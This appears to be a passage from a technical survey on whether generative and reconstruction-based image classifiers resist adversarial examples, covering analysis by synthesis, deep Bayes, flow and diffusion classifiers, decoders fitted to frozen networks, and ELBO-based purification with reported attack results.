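Analysis by synthesis was much more robust than the other models to changes with a small ℓ2 norm, but it failed almost completely against changes with a max norm of 0.3. This is partly because changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 norm of 8.4, while the median attack on this model needed only 2.3. Binarising the pixels made the model much more robust in the max norm, but it did the same for an ordinary convolutional network. The adversarially trained network resisted the kind of change it was trained on but failed when the attacker could alter a few pixels by any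 amount.

The smallest successful attacks on the analysis-by-synthesis models often produced images that looked as if they could belong to either class. When changes to the adversarially trained network's inputs were visible, they mostly didn't look meaningful to people. One of the attacks used against analysis by synthesis moves the image towards a reconstruction of the wrong class, which naturally produces in-between digits. However, Schott and colleagues displayed the smallest change found by any attack, so they would have shown a subtler change if they had found one.

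They also warn that the latent search prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients through the model, which may have made the model look more robust than it is. They tested it with estimated gradients and with attacks that need only the final label, but a better attack could exist. The method also takes much more computation as the number of classes grows, because each class needs its own autoencoder and its own search.

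### Deep Bayes classifiers and a stronger attack

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, tested a cheaper design, which they call a deep Bayes classifier. It keeps the encoder and draws ten latent vectors for each candidate class instead of searching for the best one. Their most robust version assumes that a latent vector z generates both the label and the image:

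p(x, z, y) = p(z) · p(y|z) · p(x|z)

PGD with a max-norm budget of 0.3 on MNIST reduced the accuracy of four such classifiers to between 2.3% and 29.7%. They did better than comparable classifiers that model only the label, but were far from robust. As with analysis by synthesis, some attacks searching for small ℓ2 changes produced digits that looked ambiguous to people.

For natural images, Li and colleagues mostly used a two-class task, aeroplanes against frogs, because two of their classifiers reached less than 50% accuracy on clean images from the full CIFAR-10. Under PGD with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the four classifiers kept between 67.3% and 83.9% accuracy on images that every model had classified correctly before the attack. To handle all ten classes, Li and colleagues gave the generative classifier features from VGG16, an ordinary trained network, instead of raw pixels. This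 raised clean accuracy to about 90%, but it also let the attacker target VGG16.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined the most robust design using the original code and models. The design's score for each class combines the reconstruction error, the loss of the label decoder p(y|z) and two terms for the latent vector. The paper found that only the label loss mattered, because the other terms hardly differed between classes. A PGD attack on that loss alone cut accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST (with a budget of 0.3) and CIFAR-10 (with a budget of 8/255).

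This finding matters for the idea that reconstruction makes a classifier robust, because the model reconstructed images but the quality of the reconstruction barely influenced its choice of class. It behaved much like the jointly trained models in the previous section, in which a label decoder and an image decoder share a latent vector. The result does not carry over directly to analysis by synthesis, which has no label decoder to attack in this way.

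For CIFAR-10, the attacker chose a clean image of another class and altered the input until its VGG16 features matched that image's, which fooled both the classifier and its detector every time. On MNIST, each attempt to fool both had about a 90% chance of success, and the failures were due to random sampling. The classifier mislabeled an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time just from drawing different latent vectors.

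### Why natural photographs are harder

The trouble on CIFAR-10 goes beyond one badly balanced score. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) studied flow models, which turn an image into a latent vector through reversible steps. These models can calculate the exact likelihood of an image under each class instead of relying on the ELBO.

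It also means that the decoder always returns the attacked image with no reconstruction error. If the attacked image still looks like its original class, so does the reconstruction, whatever label the model predicts. A classifier can therefore model the images of every class and still show no agreement between its prediction and the reconstruction.

Fetaya and colleagues attribute the weakness to how such models learn. A photograph's log-likelihood is in the thousands, and most of it comes from textures, lighting and background. Knowing which of ten classes the photograph belongs to improves the log-likelihood by at most log 10, or about 2.3. Training for likelihood alone gave a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 56.8%, and adding a classification loss raised it to between 83% and 84%.

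The model gives the right class a probability of 99.999% when that class's log-likelihood is only about 14 higher than any other's. Log-likelihoods differ by much more than that between ordinary photographs. A photograph's likelihood under the wrong label is therefore not unusual, and a detector based on likelihood will accept it.

Fetaya and colleagues tested this by blending pairs of real images from different classes. A detector should reject the halfway images, since they show two things at once. The detector accepted every step of the blend for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs of MNIST digits, but for 100% of 1,179 pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs, even though its threshold rejected about a fifth of real test photographs. The model assigned the blended photographs a slightly higher likelihood, on average, than the real ones.

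An attacker can exploit such a path. The boundary attack starts from an image of another class and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. The defence-aware version also avoids images that the detector would reject. On CIFAR-10, this version succeeded on every image within an ℓ2 distance of 33/255, or about 0.13. On MNIST it never succeeded, because the detector rejected the images along the path and the attack got stuck. This failure was partly due to a limitation of the attack, since the simpler version, which ignored the detector, fooled both the classifier and the detector on 36% to 43% of digits within a distance of 1.5.

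To test whether the background was responsible, the researchers placed MNIST digits on grey CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The digits could still be classified with 98% accuracy, but the likelihoods of the blended images now behaved as they had for photographs. In the bound for analysis by synthesis, the distances to the nearest picture of the right class and the nearest picture of a wrong class both come mainly from the background, so the difference between them carries little information about the digit.

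A better generative model would not necessarily solve the problem. Fetaya and colleagues prove that a model can match the true distribution of images and labels as closely as desired and still be vulnerable. In their example, nearly all the images of one class lie in a thin outer shell of a high-dimensional ball. The model labels the inside of the ball wrongly, which barely affects its fit because images hardly ever occur there. An attacker can move an image from the shell to the inside with a small change that also raises the image's likelihood, so the detector accepts it. This works for about half of all images. The example is artificial, but it rules out any general guarantee based only on how well the model fits the data.

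### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have made the generative approach workable for photographs. As *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) explains, a diffusion classifier adds random noise to the input and asks the model to predict that noise once for each candidate label. It repeats this with several noise levels and samples, then chooses the label with the lowest average error:

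predicted class = the y that minimises the average of ‖n − n̂(x_t, t, y)‖²

Here n is the added noise, x_t is the image at noise level t, and n̂ is the model's prediction of the noise when given the label y. One model covers all the classes, so each class doesn't need its own autoencoder. The label can also be a text description. According to *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), the first method of this kind, with no training for the task, outperformed a version of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text.

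The background can still dominate the score. The survey describes a newer method that gives more weight to errors on the main object, because they distinguish the classes better than errors elsewhere. It also reports that diffusion classifiers do better on concepts that were common in their training data. The decoder prior can therefore influence the label as well as the reconstruction.

Recent evidence on robustness is favourable but limited. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) says that generative classifiers resist adversarial attacks and make mistakes similar to people's. But it also notes that the competitive models on RobustBench rely on adversarial training, and its own method uses diffusion models to improve the training of an ordinary classifier. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports good robustness without adversarial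 training from small classifiers that take a diffusion model's internal features as input. These classifiers do not compare how well each class explains the image, as diffusion classifiers do, so their results provide little evidence about that approach.

Strong attacks on diffusion classifiers require a lot of computation. With 1,000 classes, ten noise levels and ten noise samples at each level, classifying one image takes 100,000 predictions, and a gradient-based attacker has to backpropagate through them at every step. Random noise also makes each gradient unreliable, as it did for deep Bayes classifiers. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how both problems led researchers to overestimate the robustness of diffusion-based purification. When one evaluation controlled the randomness, robust accuracy fell to 16.8%. That result is for purification rather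 than classification, but any robustness figure for a diffusion classifier needs the same check.

A diffusion classifier can choose a label without producing a finished picture. To measure agreement, an experimenter would therefore have to add noise to an attacked image and have the model remove it, guided by the predicted class. Whether the result agrees with the prediction would largely depend on the amount of noise. With little noise, the result stays close to the input and shows the original class, but with a lot of noise, almost nothing of the input remains and the model generates an image of whatever class it is given. A fair test would repeat the process with other labels at the same noise level and count agreement only where the predicted label gives a clearer picture than the others.

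## Decoders fitted to an already trained classifier

In the experiments below, a classifier is trained only to predict labels, and its weights are then frozen. A decoder reconstructs an image from the features or logits the classifier computes for an attacked image. The decoder receives no class label and had no influence on the features, so agreement here would be stronger evidence about the classifier than agreement in a capsule network.

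### Two ways to invert a frozen network

One method searches for an image whose features match the recorded ones. If Φ(x) stands for the features of an image x at the chosen layer, and x₀ is the image to recover, the search solves

minimise over x: ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖ + λ · R(x)

R is an image prior, a penalty on pictures that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. The search starts from noise or another picture and follows the network's gradients. Teterwak and colleagues point out that the result depends strongly on the starting picture and doesn't resemble a natural image without the prior. With the prior, some of what appears in the picture comes from R rather than the network.

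For an attacked image, the search could return the image itself, which matches its own features exactly and still shows the original class. The search could also return a very different picture with the same features, and the features alone provide no basis for choosing between the two.

The other method trains a decoder on pairs of images and their features. The trained decoder can then reconstruct any new image in one or a few passes. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) explains that a decoder trained on squared pixel error returns roughly the average of the images that share the same features, which is blurred wherever those images differ. A generative decoder produces one sharp image that could have had those features, and makes up the details that the features don't determine.

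Those made-up details can account for much of a picture's quality. Perera and colleagues compared several earlier decoders on the same features from ConvNeXt, a convolutional image classifier. Among the single-pass decoders, the LPIPS distance to the original ranged from 0.654 for the worst to 0.201 for the best. The same two decoders differed much less in peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the squared pixel error falls, scoring 20.8 and 21.9 decibels. Most of the better decoder's advantage probably came from plausible detail that it made up rather than recovered from the features.

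An ideal generative decoder would pick at random from the clean images that have the given features, favouring the more common ones. It would not output the attacked image, because the training data contains no attacked images. Its output therefore depends on whether the clean images with the most similar features belong mainly to the original class or to the predicted one. If no clean image has similar features, the decoder's training does not determine its output.

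### How far a small change can move the features

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) measured how closely an attacker can match another image's features. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on Restricted ImageNet, which groups animal photographs into nine classes such as dog, bird and fish. One was trained normally and the other adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 3. PGD with the same budget cut the first network's accuracy from 98.0% to 4.7% and the second's from 92.4% to 81.9%.

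They then took a source image x₁ and changed it to match the features of an unrelated target image x₂ in the layer just before the logits:

minimise over δ: ‖Φ(x₁ + δ) − Φ(x₂)‖₂

Engstrom and colleagues used no image prior or trained decoder in this search because they consider the pictures those methods produce "not fully faithful to the model". On the robust network, the search produced images that resembled the target, whichever source image it started from. On the ordinary network, the result often still looked like the source, even though its features nearly matched the target's.

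Suppose a picture of a dog has been changed so slightly that it still looks like a dog, but an ordinary network now gives it the features of a bird. A decoder that receives only those features cannot distinguish the altered picture from a picture of a bird, so one trained on clean images should draw a bird. An ordinary classifier's prediction and the reconstruction from a decoder fitted afterwards can therefore agree, at least when the attacker targets the features as well as the label. Engstrom and colleagues did not fit a decoder to check this.

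They also repeated the search with a limit on how much the image could change. The ordinary network's features still came close to the target's when the image had barely changed, but the robust network's features did so only when the limit was much larger than the budget used in training. Even under a tight limit, the altered image began to show some visible traits of the target.

A small attack on a robust network therefore changes its features only slightly. The label can still change if the image was already close to a class boundary, but the reconstruction should change little. This suggests that successful attacks produce less agreement on a robust classifier than on an ordinary one, which may seem backwards if agreement is supposed to indicate robustness.

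### Reconstructions from ImageNet logits

Teterwak and colleagues compared reconstructions from three frozen ImageNet classifiers: a ResNet-152 with ordinary training, a ResNet-152 with adversarial training, and an ordinarily trained Inception-V3, which is an older design. For each classifier, they trained a generator that produces 64 by 64 pixel images. The generator is based on BigGAN, which normally generates an image from a class label and random noise, but it takes the classifier's 1,000 logits in place of the label, along with 120 random numbers.

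The logits adjust every normalisation layer in the generator. If y is a value inside such a layer and z is the logit vector, the layer computes

y′ = γ(z) · (y − mean) ÷ (standard deviation) + β(z)

where γ and β are small networks that learn how the logits should scale and shift the values. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real photographs from generated ones. It scores a picture x as

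D(x, z) = (w₁ + W₂z) · Ψ(x)

where Ψ(x) is a list of features that the discriminator computes from the picture. The w₁ part scores how realistic the picture looks, and the W₂z part scores how well it fits the logits. The generator learns only by trying to raise this score. Its training never compares a reconstruction with the original photograph pixel by pixel, so any resemblance between them must come through the logits.

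The reconstructions closely resembled the originals. They generally kept the colours, textures and background, but often mirrored the image, moved objects or changed how many there were. The average LPIPS distance was 0.314 for the robust ResNet, 0.376 for the ordinary one and 0.388 for Inception. Four people each compared pairs of reconstructions for 64 photographs, and chose the robust network's as closer to the original 76.5% of the time. They were almost evenly split between the ordinary ResNet and Inception, choosing the ResNet's 52.7% of the time.

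Teterwak and colleagues then attacked the two ResNets using FGSM with ε = 0.1. For the robust network, the reconstructions of attacked images were about as faithful as those of clean images it misclassified. Shapes and other visual elements stayed largely intact even though the label was wrong, so the prediction and the reconstruction disagreed.

The attack sometimes made the original object unrecognisable in the ordinary network's reconstructions. In one example, a fire engine changed colour and shape until it no longer looked like a fire engine. Teterwak and colleagues do not say that it resembled the predicted class, so the example does not clearly show that the reconstruction agreed with the classifier's prediction.

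The contrast between the two networks fits the prediction from Engstrom and colleagues' experiment. However, the only evidence for it is the displayed pictures, and if a small change to an image can flip a robust network's prediction, the image was probably already near a decision boundary.

The only figures for the class of the reconstructions come from non-adversarial images. Teterwak and colleagues reconstructed 500 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, ran each reconstruction through the same classifier, and counted how often it received the same label as the original photograph.

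| Classifier | Photographs it had classified correctly | Photographs it had classified incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-152 | 54% | 35% |
| Ordinary ResNet-152 | 49.3% | 29.9% |

With 500 photographs, the difference of about five points between the two networks could be due to chance. The difference between correctly and incorrectly classified photographs is much larger, which surprised Teterwak and colleagues because they saw no such difference in the quality of the reconstructions. It probably arises partly because misclassified photographs tend to lie near a decision boundary, where a slightly different image can easily get a different label.

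The low figures also make the classifier an unreliable test of this decoder, since its label changed after reconstruction for about half of the photographs it had originally classified correctly. The right-hand column is in effect an agreement rate for ordinary mistakes, measured with the classifier that made them. A rate of about a third is far above what random guessing would give among so many classes, so the reconstructions do preserve something that led to the wrong label. That could be a pattern people don't notice, as in toy Model B, or a real resemblance, since ImageNet includes many classes that people also confuse, such as similar breeds of dog.

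### Experiments in which the drawn class changed

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, found a clearer case of agreement. They fitted diffusion decoders to the 2,048 pooled features of several frozen ResNet-50 networks. One network had been trained on class labels. Others, including SimCLR and SwAV, were self-supervised, meaning they had been trained without labels, partly by learning to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. Each self-supervised network also needed a linear classifier, trained on its features, to produce a label that could be attacked.

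Bordes and colleagues used FGSM to attack a single photograph of a dog, aiming for the class "lion", at several values of ε. With the supervised network, both the label and the reconstruction became a lion, even when ε was too small to change the photograph noticeably. With the self-supervised networks, the reconstruction still showed a dog, and the label stayed the same or changed to another breed, until ε exceeded about 0.5 and the perturbation became visible. The paper does not say what pixel scale ε refers to, so these values cannot be compared with the perturbation sizes in other studies.

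The lion is a good example of agreement without joint training. The attacks on the self-supervised networks mostly failed to make the classifier choose anything other than a dog, so those results are not examples of disagreement. The comparison mainly shows that a single-step attack was less effective against the self-supervised networks on this photograph. An attack with more steps might have produced a lion with those networks too.

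Bordes and colleagues suggest that supervised training makes features more fragile because it gives all images of a class similar features, so a small shift can change which images are nearest. They support this with a test on clean images, in which they ranked 50,000 validation photographs by how close their features were to those of each generated image. The original photograph had an average rank of 1.01 for SwAV and 1.16 for SimCLR, but 5.65 for the supervised network. The supervised features evidently identify the individual photograph less precisely, so the decoder can generate a wider range of images from them.

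Bordes and colleagues took their procedure from Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, who followed an attack through the layers of a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Their decoder separates what a layer's features record about an image from what they leave out, such as the exact pose. A reversible network, t, learns to express the left-out part as a second vector, v. Given a clean image x and its attacked version x′, they calculated v from x and combined it with the features of x′:

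reconstruction = D( t⁻¹( v given Φ(x′) ) )

Here t⁻¹ turns the two vectors into the latent vector of a separately trained autoencoder, and D is that autoencoder's decoder. Since v stays the same, any change in the picture must come from the change in the features.

In the main example, FGSM made the network label a Siamese cat as a mountain lion. As Rombach and colleagues decoded deeper layers, the reconstructions gradually came to look more like a mountain lion. The attack changed the reconstruction most at the layers whose features discarded the most information about the image. In four further examples, the attack changed the label from African hunting dog to dhole, from snow leopard to leopard, from West Highland white terrier to Yorkshire terrier, and from Blenheim spaniel to Japanese spaniel.

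The animals in each of the five pairs look alike. A small change in the reconstruction is enough to make a snow leopard look like a leopard, whereas turning a cat into a fire engine would require a new shape. The two studies therefore show that agreement can occur with a decoder fitted to an ordinary classifier, but their evidence is six photographs of animals, and the classes clearly differ in only one pair, the dog and the lion.

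### Decoders for current vision encoders

Decoders in studies from 2025 and 2026 reconstruct clean photographs in much greater detail than the decoders in these experiments. The studies did not report reconstructions of adversarial images, but their results show which features would give a fair test.

*FeatInv* reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class, from the last layer of three frozen classifiers. One version of the decoder received the full feature map, which records where each feature occurs, and another received only the average over all positions. The table gives the share of reconstructions for which the classifier's top prediction was the same as for the original photograph.

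| Frozen classifier | From the full feature map | From averaged features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% |

Reconstruction from averaged features changed the label of about four in five clean photographs, which made the effect of an attack hard to distinguish. Averaging is not the only cause, since Bordes and colleagues obtained recognisable dogs from pooled features with a different decoder. Still, the full feature map is a much better starting point for reconstruction.

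*FeatInv* also tested whether other classifiers could recognise the reconstructions. For images reconstructed from SwinV2's features, the label matched 81% of the time when SwinV2 itself classified them, 79% with ConvNeXt and 77% with ResNet50. Testing with a different classifier therefore gives almost the same match rate and avoids the circular test described earlier.

The encoder's training affects how much of the image a decoder can recover. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compared two encoders with the same architecture, SigLIP and SigLIP2. SigLIP learns by matching images to captions, while SigLIP2 also learns to write captions and predict hidden parts of images. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals at all four resolutions tested, and higher resolutions preserved more detail.

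For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, these encoders produce a 14 by 14 grid with 768 numbers at each position. That makes 150,528 numbers, as many as the image has colour values, so the features can hold nearly everything in the image. If an attacker changed the label assigned by a small classifier added on top of the encoder, a good decoder might still return the attacked image, as the reversible flow models did.

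An image can also be recovered from features that have changed a great deal. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added random noise to the features of 64 ImageNet photographs and then searched for images whose features matched the noisy ones. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, an older convolutional classifier, they recovered the photographs accurately even when the noisy features correlated at only 0.3 with the originals. In CLIP, this worked only in the lower layers.

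This tolerance could explain how a reconstruction stays faithful after an attack has moved the features a long way. But Onoo and colleagues tested only noise, which moves the features in random directions, whereas an attacker looks for a direction that changes the label.

### Why these results differ from joint training

In the published examples of digits and clothing, jointly trained models often reconstructed adversarial images as the wrong class, while fitted decoders have done so only in some experiments. Five differences between the experiments could explain this, and the table shows how far the studies described here have tested each one.

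| Possible explanation | Tested? |
|---|---|
| Weaker attacks | Partly, with several values of ε on one photograph |
| One attack step instead of many | No |
| The layer that the decoder receives | Yes, on five photographs |
| Image detail that survives in the logits | Partly, by altering the logits of clean images |
| Decoders trained only on clean features | Partly, on unusual images but not attacked ones |

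Weak attacks do not obviously explain the faithful reconstructions that Teterwak and colleagues obtained. Their ε of 0.1 is about 26/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1, and about 13/255 if they run from −1 to 1. Both exceed the 8/255 common in tests on colour images. Bordes and colleagues saw the lion appear at small values of ε. However, ε does not measure how far an attack moved the image past the class boundary, and none of these studies measured how reconstructions varied with the classifier's confidence in the wrong class.

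The number of attack steps is easier to separate from the other differences. All three studies of attacked images used FGSM, which takes one step, whereas the studies of jointly trained models mainly used PGD, which takes several. PGD would usually make the classifier more confident in the wrong label, but it would not necessarily change the decoded picture more, since it moved the features slightly less than FGSM did in Liu and colleagues' digit classifier. Running both attacks through the same fitted decoder would show whether the number of steps matters, with little extra work.

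Rombach and colleagues tested the effect of the layer directly by using the same attack and the same kind of decoder throughout the network. The reconstructed image changed more at deeper layers. This trend suggests that the reconstruction should agree most with the classifier's prediction at the logits, the deepest layer, but Teterwak and colleagues found that reconstructions from their robust network's logits still showed the original objects. The choice of layer can explain faithful reconstructions from early features, but not this result. Adversarial training is a better candidate, because it limits how far a small attack can move the features.

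The logits also hold information about the image that doesn't affect the label. Teterwak and colleagues showed this by adding the same constant to all 1,000 logits, which leaves every class probability unchanged. For the robust network, the reconstructions changed in contrast and sharpness and sometimes in shape. In one picture, three hockey players merged into one. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant, which changes the classifier's confidence but not its choice, also mainly affected contrast and sharpness.

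An attack could therefore change the label while leaving most of the image information in place. The earlier experiments on AlexNet support this, since a decoder could still reconstruct images after the five largest class probabilities had been removed. A more direct test would swap the logits of the top two classes for a clean image and decode the result. If the object stayed the same, the decoder must be relying on the other 998 values. The KL penalty leaves less room for such detail in the latent vector of a small variational autoencoder.

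The decoder's training data could push the result in either direction. A variational autoencoder's decoder is trained on random draws around each latent vector, which exposes it to slight variations in its input. A fitted decoder is normally trained only on the exact features of clean images. Allakhverdov and colleagues warn that such a decoder can produce implausible pictures from features unlike those in its training data, but they leave open how large this problem is.

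Bordes and colleagues demonstrated the problem with segmentation maps, which here are pictures of street scenes with each kind of object filled in with a flat colour. A decoder trained on ImageNet reconstructed them badly, but one trained on segmentation maps, using the same frozen encoder, reconstructed them almost exactly. The features therefore contained the necessary information, but the first decoder could not use it.

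The same test would work for attacked images. An experimenter could train a second decoder on the features of attacked images, paired with the clean originals. It would need testing on attacks not used in training, because it could learn to undo one particular attack instead of recovering the original object from the features. If it reconstructed a dog where the first decoder had produced a lion, the features would still contain information about the dog, and the lion would have come partly from the first decoder's training.

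The images also differed: most evidence for agreement in jointly trained models comes from digits and clothing, while the fitted decoders worked on photographs. Jointly trained models showed only weak agreement on the photographs in CIFAR-10, so the timing of the decoder's training may matter less than the comparison suggests. An experimenter could isolate the effect of timing by training two digit classifiers of the same design, one jointly with a decoder and one alone, then freezing both, fitting a new decoder to each, and attacking both classifiers with the same PGD settings.

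## Whether agreement makes a classifier robust

A classifier's prediction can agree with the autoencoder's reconstruction and still be wrong under attack. Yang and colleagues tested variational models on images of digits, clothing and house numbers. When the models predicted the wrong class, their reconstructions tended to show that class too, and AutoAttack cut their accuracy to 0.33% or less. The same work gives conditions under which agreement lets a defender repair an attacked image by changing it until the decoder can reconstruct it well again.

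### What perfect agreement would guarantee

Let E be the encoder, D the decoder, h the classifier that reads the latent vector and G the imaginary human-level classifier. In these symbols, the condition for perfect semantic consistency is

h(z) = G(D(z)) for every latent vector z

The definition asks nothing of the encoder, which may be as easy to fool as before.

Lemma 1 is the result proved earlier for small variational models, where τ was the human tolerance and r was the clean reconstruction error, written here as κ. If an attack of size at most (τ − κ)/2 succeeds, the reconstruction error must be above (τ + κ)/2.

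Theorem 1 covers the repair. The defender adds a second change, ε, to the attacked image x′, also of size at most (τ − κ)/2. If x′ + ε then has a reconstruction error of κ or less, the classifier labels it correctly. The new reconstruction lies within

(τ − κ)/2 + (τ − κ)/2 + κ = τ

of the clean image, so people see the original class in it, and a consistent classifier gives the same answer.

A suitable repair always exists, because subtracting the attacker's perturbation restores the clean image and its error of κ. Any search that finds the smallest error within the allowed distance will therefore reach κ or lower, even if it finds a different repair and the defender doesn't know κ.

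Toy Model A meets the definition, since its label is the sign of z and its decoder outputs (z, 0). A person's answer changes only when a reaches zero, so τ is just under 1, and κ is 0. The attack moved b by 0.06, far below the limit of about 0.5. By the lemma, the reconstruction error must therefore be above about 0.5, and it was 1.20.

An image has zero reconstruction error in Model A only if b = 0. Every such image within 0.5 of the attacked image, (1, −0.06), has a positive a and gets the correct label. Gradient descent on the error moves b back to 0 without changing a, which restores the correct label even though the attack had removed the class from the latent vector. The input (−1, 0.04) has the same latent vector z as the attacked image, but the error also depends on the input, so the same procedure moves that input to (−1, 0).

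Toy Model B violates the definition because its predicted label changed while its reconstruction still showed the original class. Its reconstruction error stayed at zero, so a defender cannot reduce it further.

If the classifier's prediction and the autoencoder's reconstruction agreed perfectly, a successful attack would show up as reconstruction error and could be reversed. The classifier and the repair step would be robust only in combination. Even with flawless reconstructions, this robustness is guaranteed only for perturbations up to half the size that humans tolerate.

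### How the purifier searches

Yang and colleagues turn the theorem into a purification algorithm:

1. Add a small random change to the input, within a purification budget.
2. Encode and decode the result, and calculate its ELBO.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the ELBO.
4. Clip the total change to the budget and the pixels to their valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, 96 times for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST or 32 times for colour images.
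6. Do all this from 16 random starts, keep the image with the best score and classify it.

The procedure is PGD with a different objective, and it needs no label. In the main experiments, the purification budget equals the attack budget, which is 50/255 for greyscale images and 8/255 for colour images.

The theorem involves only reconstruction error, but the ELBO also includes the KL term. Yang and colleagues use the KL term because they doubt that real models are consistent everywhere. They expect the label and the picture to match mainly for common latent vectors, and the KL term pulls the search towards those vectors.

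The search is slow. Purifying 256 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-50 took 17.65 seconds on an older graphics processor, roughly a hundred times as long as classification alone.

On CelebA portraits, the search brought the latent vectors back towards their original positions. The mean squared difference from the clean reconstructions, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, was 416.72 for attacked images and 33.56 for purified ones. Such a close return may be unusual. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how several purifiers respond to local changes and found that they more often suppress or redirect a perturbation than restore the original response. The theorem permits any repair that satisfies its conditions, including one that does not restore the original response.

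### Results against both kinds of attacker

An attacker who doesn't know about the purifier tries only to fool the classifier, but one who does know needs an image that the classifier still gets wrong after purification. Yang and colleagues tested the second case with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), an attack that targets the label of the purified image and uses an approximate gradient for the purification step.

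The table compares the variational models with plain autoencoders, which did not show agreement. The plain models have no KL term, so their purifier reduces only the reconstruction error. Without purification, all eight models had less than 1% accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Images | Autoencoder | Clean, before and after purification | AutoAttack, purified | BPDA, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Variational | 99.3% / 99.2% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
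| MNIST | Plain | 99.3% / 99.2% | 91.2% | 77.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Variational | 92.3% / 84.8% | 71.5% | 60.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain | 92.2% / 88.2% | 14.6% | 3.7% |
| SVHN | Variational | 95.3% / 86.3% | 73.5% | 64.7% |
| SVHN | Plain | 94.0% / 93.0% | 44.8% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational | 91.8% / 78.0% | 58.8% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 91.0% / 87.8% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

On three of the four data sets, purification remained effective under BPDA only for the variational models. This is the best available evidence that agreement helps a defender, but two results from the same experiments don't fit it well. On MNIST, the plain autoencoder nearly matched the variational one under BPDA, and was more accurate (77.4% against 68.0%) when both purifiers reduced only the reconstruction error. The plain model's weakness on MNIST appeared under AutoAttack in the ℓ2 norm, which reduced its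 accuracy to 20.8%. On CIFAR-10, the variational model's reconstructions were only weakly related to its wrong predictions, yet purification preserved 47.4% accuracy.

Random sampling during training could make a model easier to purify even if agreement has no effect, for example by making the decoder respond more smoothly to changes in the latent vector. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by recording, for each attacked image, whether the reconstruction showed the predicted class and whether purification restored the correct label. If agreement matters, purification should succeed more often on images whose reconstructions showed the predicted class.

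Larger networks did better. A ResNet-50 trained with a decoder kept 57.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA, but its clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 85.1%. Purification added little to a network that already resisted attack. When Yang and colleagues froze an adversarially trained encoder and fitted a decoder to it, the network's lowest accuracy under any of the reported attacks rose from 58.65% to 60.52%, and its clean accuracy fell by about two points.

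The method did poorly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Purification cut accuracy on clean images from 72.4% to 43.0%, and accuracy under the BPDA attack was only 16.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to CIFAR-100 having 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. They say 500 is too few for the model to learn well which latent vectors are common in each class.

A second defence-aware attack tried to produce both a wrong label and a high ELBO, to leave the purifier little to correct. As the attack gave more weight to the ELBO, it became worse at changing the label, while accuracy after purification hardly changed. The perturbations that succeeded seemed more closely related to the image's content, similar to how the reconstructive attack on capsule networks sometimes redrew the digit.

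Tu and colleagues applied the purifier to the forehead patches on CelebA. It raised accuracy from 13.14% to 75.75% under PGD and from 6.83% to 76.75% under the variant with momentum. Clean accuracy fell from 97.86% to 91.20%.

A patch can change its pixels by any amount, so Tu and colleagues removed the purification budget. The theorem therefore doesn't cover their experiment, because an unlimited search could turn the portrait into a different face that the model reconstructs well. The attacks also didn't account for the purifier. In the same gender task with ordinary perturbations of 8/255, Yang and colleagues measured 90.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.8% under BPDA, which does account for the purifier, so a patch attack that did the same might also lower accuracy considerably more.

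### How well real models meet the conditions

Clean images can be used to check the theory because the theorem also holds when the attacker does nothing. Any clean image that the model mislabels after purification must therefore break at least one of the theorem's conditions. The model mislabeled 0.8% of clean test images after purification on MNIST and 22% on CIFAR-10.

Finding out which condition failed is harder. Nobody has the ideal classifier G, so τ is unknown and the consistency equation can't be checked directly. Yang and colleagues give 85/255 as an example of a tolerable change on MNIST. That would limit the guarantee to attacks of 42.5/255, even if every reconstruction were perfect. Their experiments allowed 50/255 for the attack and another 50/255 for the repair. Unless people can tolerate changes of more than 100/255, the guarantee doesn't cover the 83.1% measured in those experiments.

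The definition also requires consistency at every latent vector. For a single repair, the proof uses consistency only at the latent vector of the purified image. But the defender can't know in advance which vectors the attack and the search will reach, and training covers only the neighbourhood of clean images.

Even there, training encourages consistency only indirectly, because no part of the loss compares the label with the class shown in the reconstruction. The cycle-consistency loss of Qin and colleagues makes that comparison, but it uses the network's own classifier to identify the class in the reconstruction.

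Poor reconstructions also shrink the guarantee, because the limit (τ − κ)/2 falls as κ rises. Yang and colleagues use this to explain why purification worked better on house numbers than on CIFAR-10, which has the same image size and number of classes. The explanation is plausible, but house numbers are also easier to classify.

They also offer other reasons for the loss of accuracy on clean images. The search may raise a clean image's ELBO beyond the point where doing so helps, and nothing forces the purifier to respond smoothly to small changes in its input. They suggest purifying only when an attack seems likely, for example when the reconstructions before and after purification differ greatly. This would leave most clean images unchanged, but an attacker who knew about the defence would try to avoid triggering the check.

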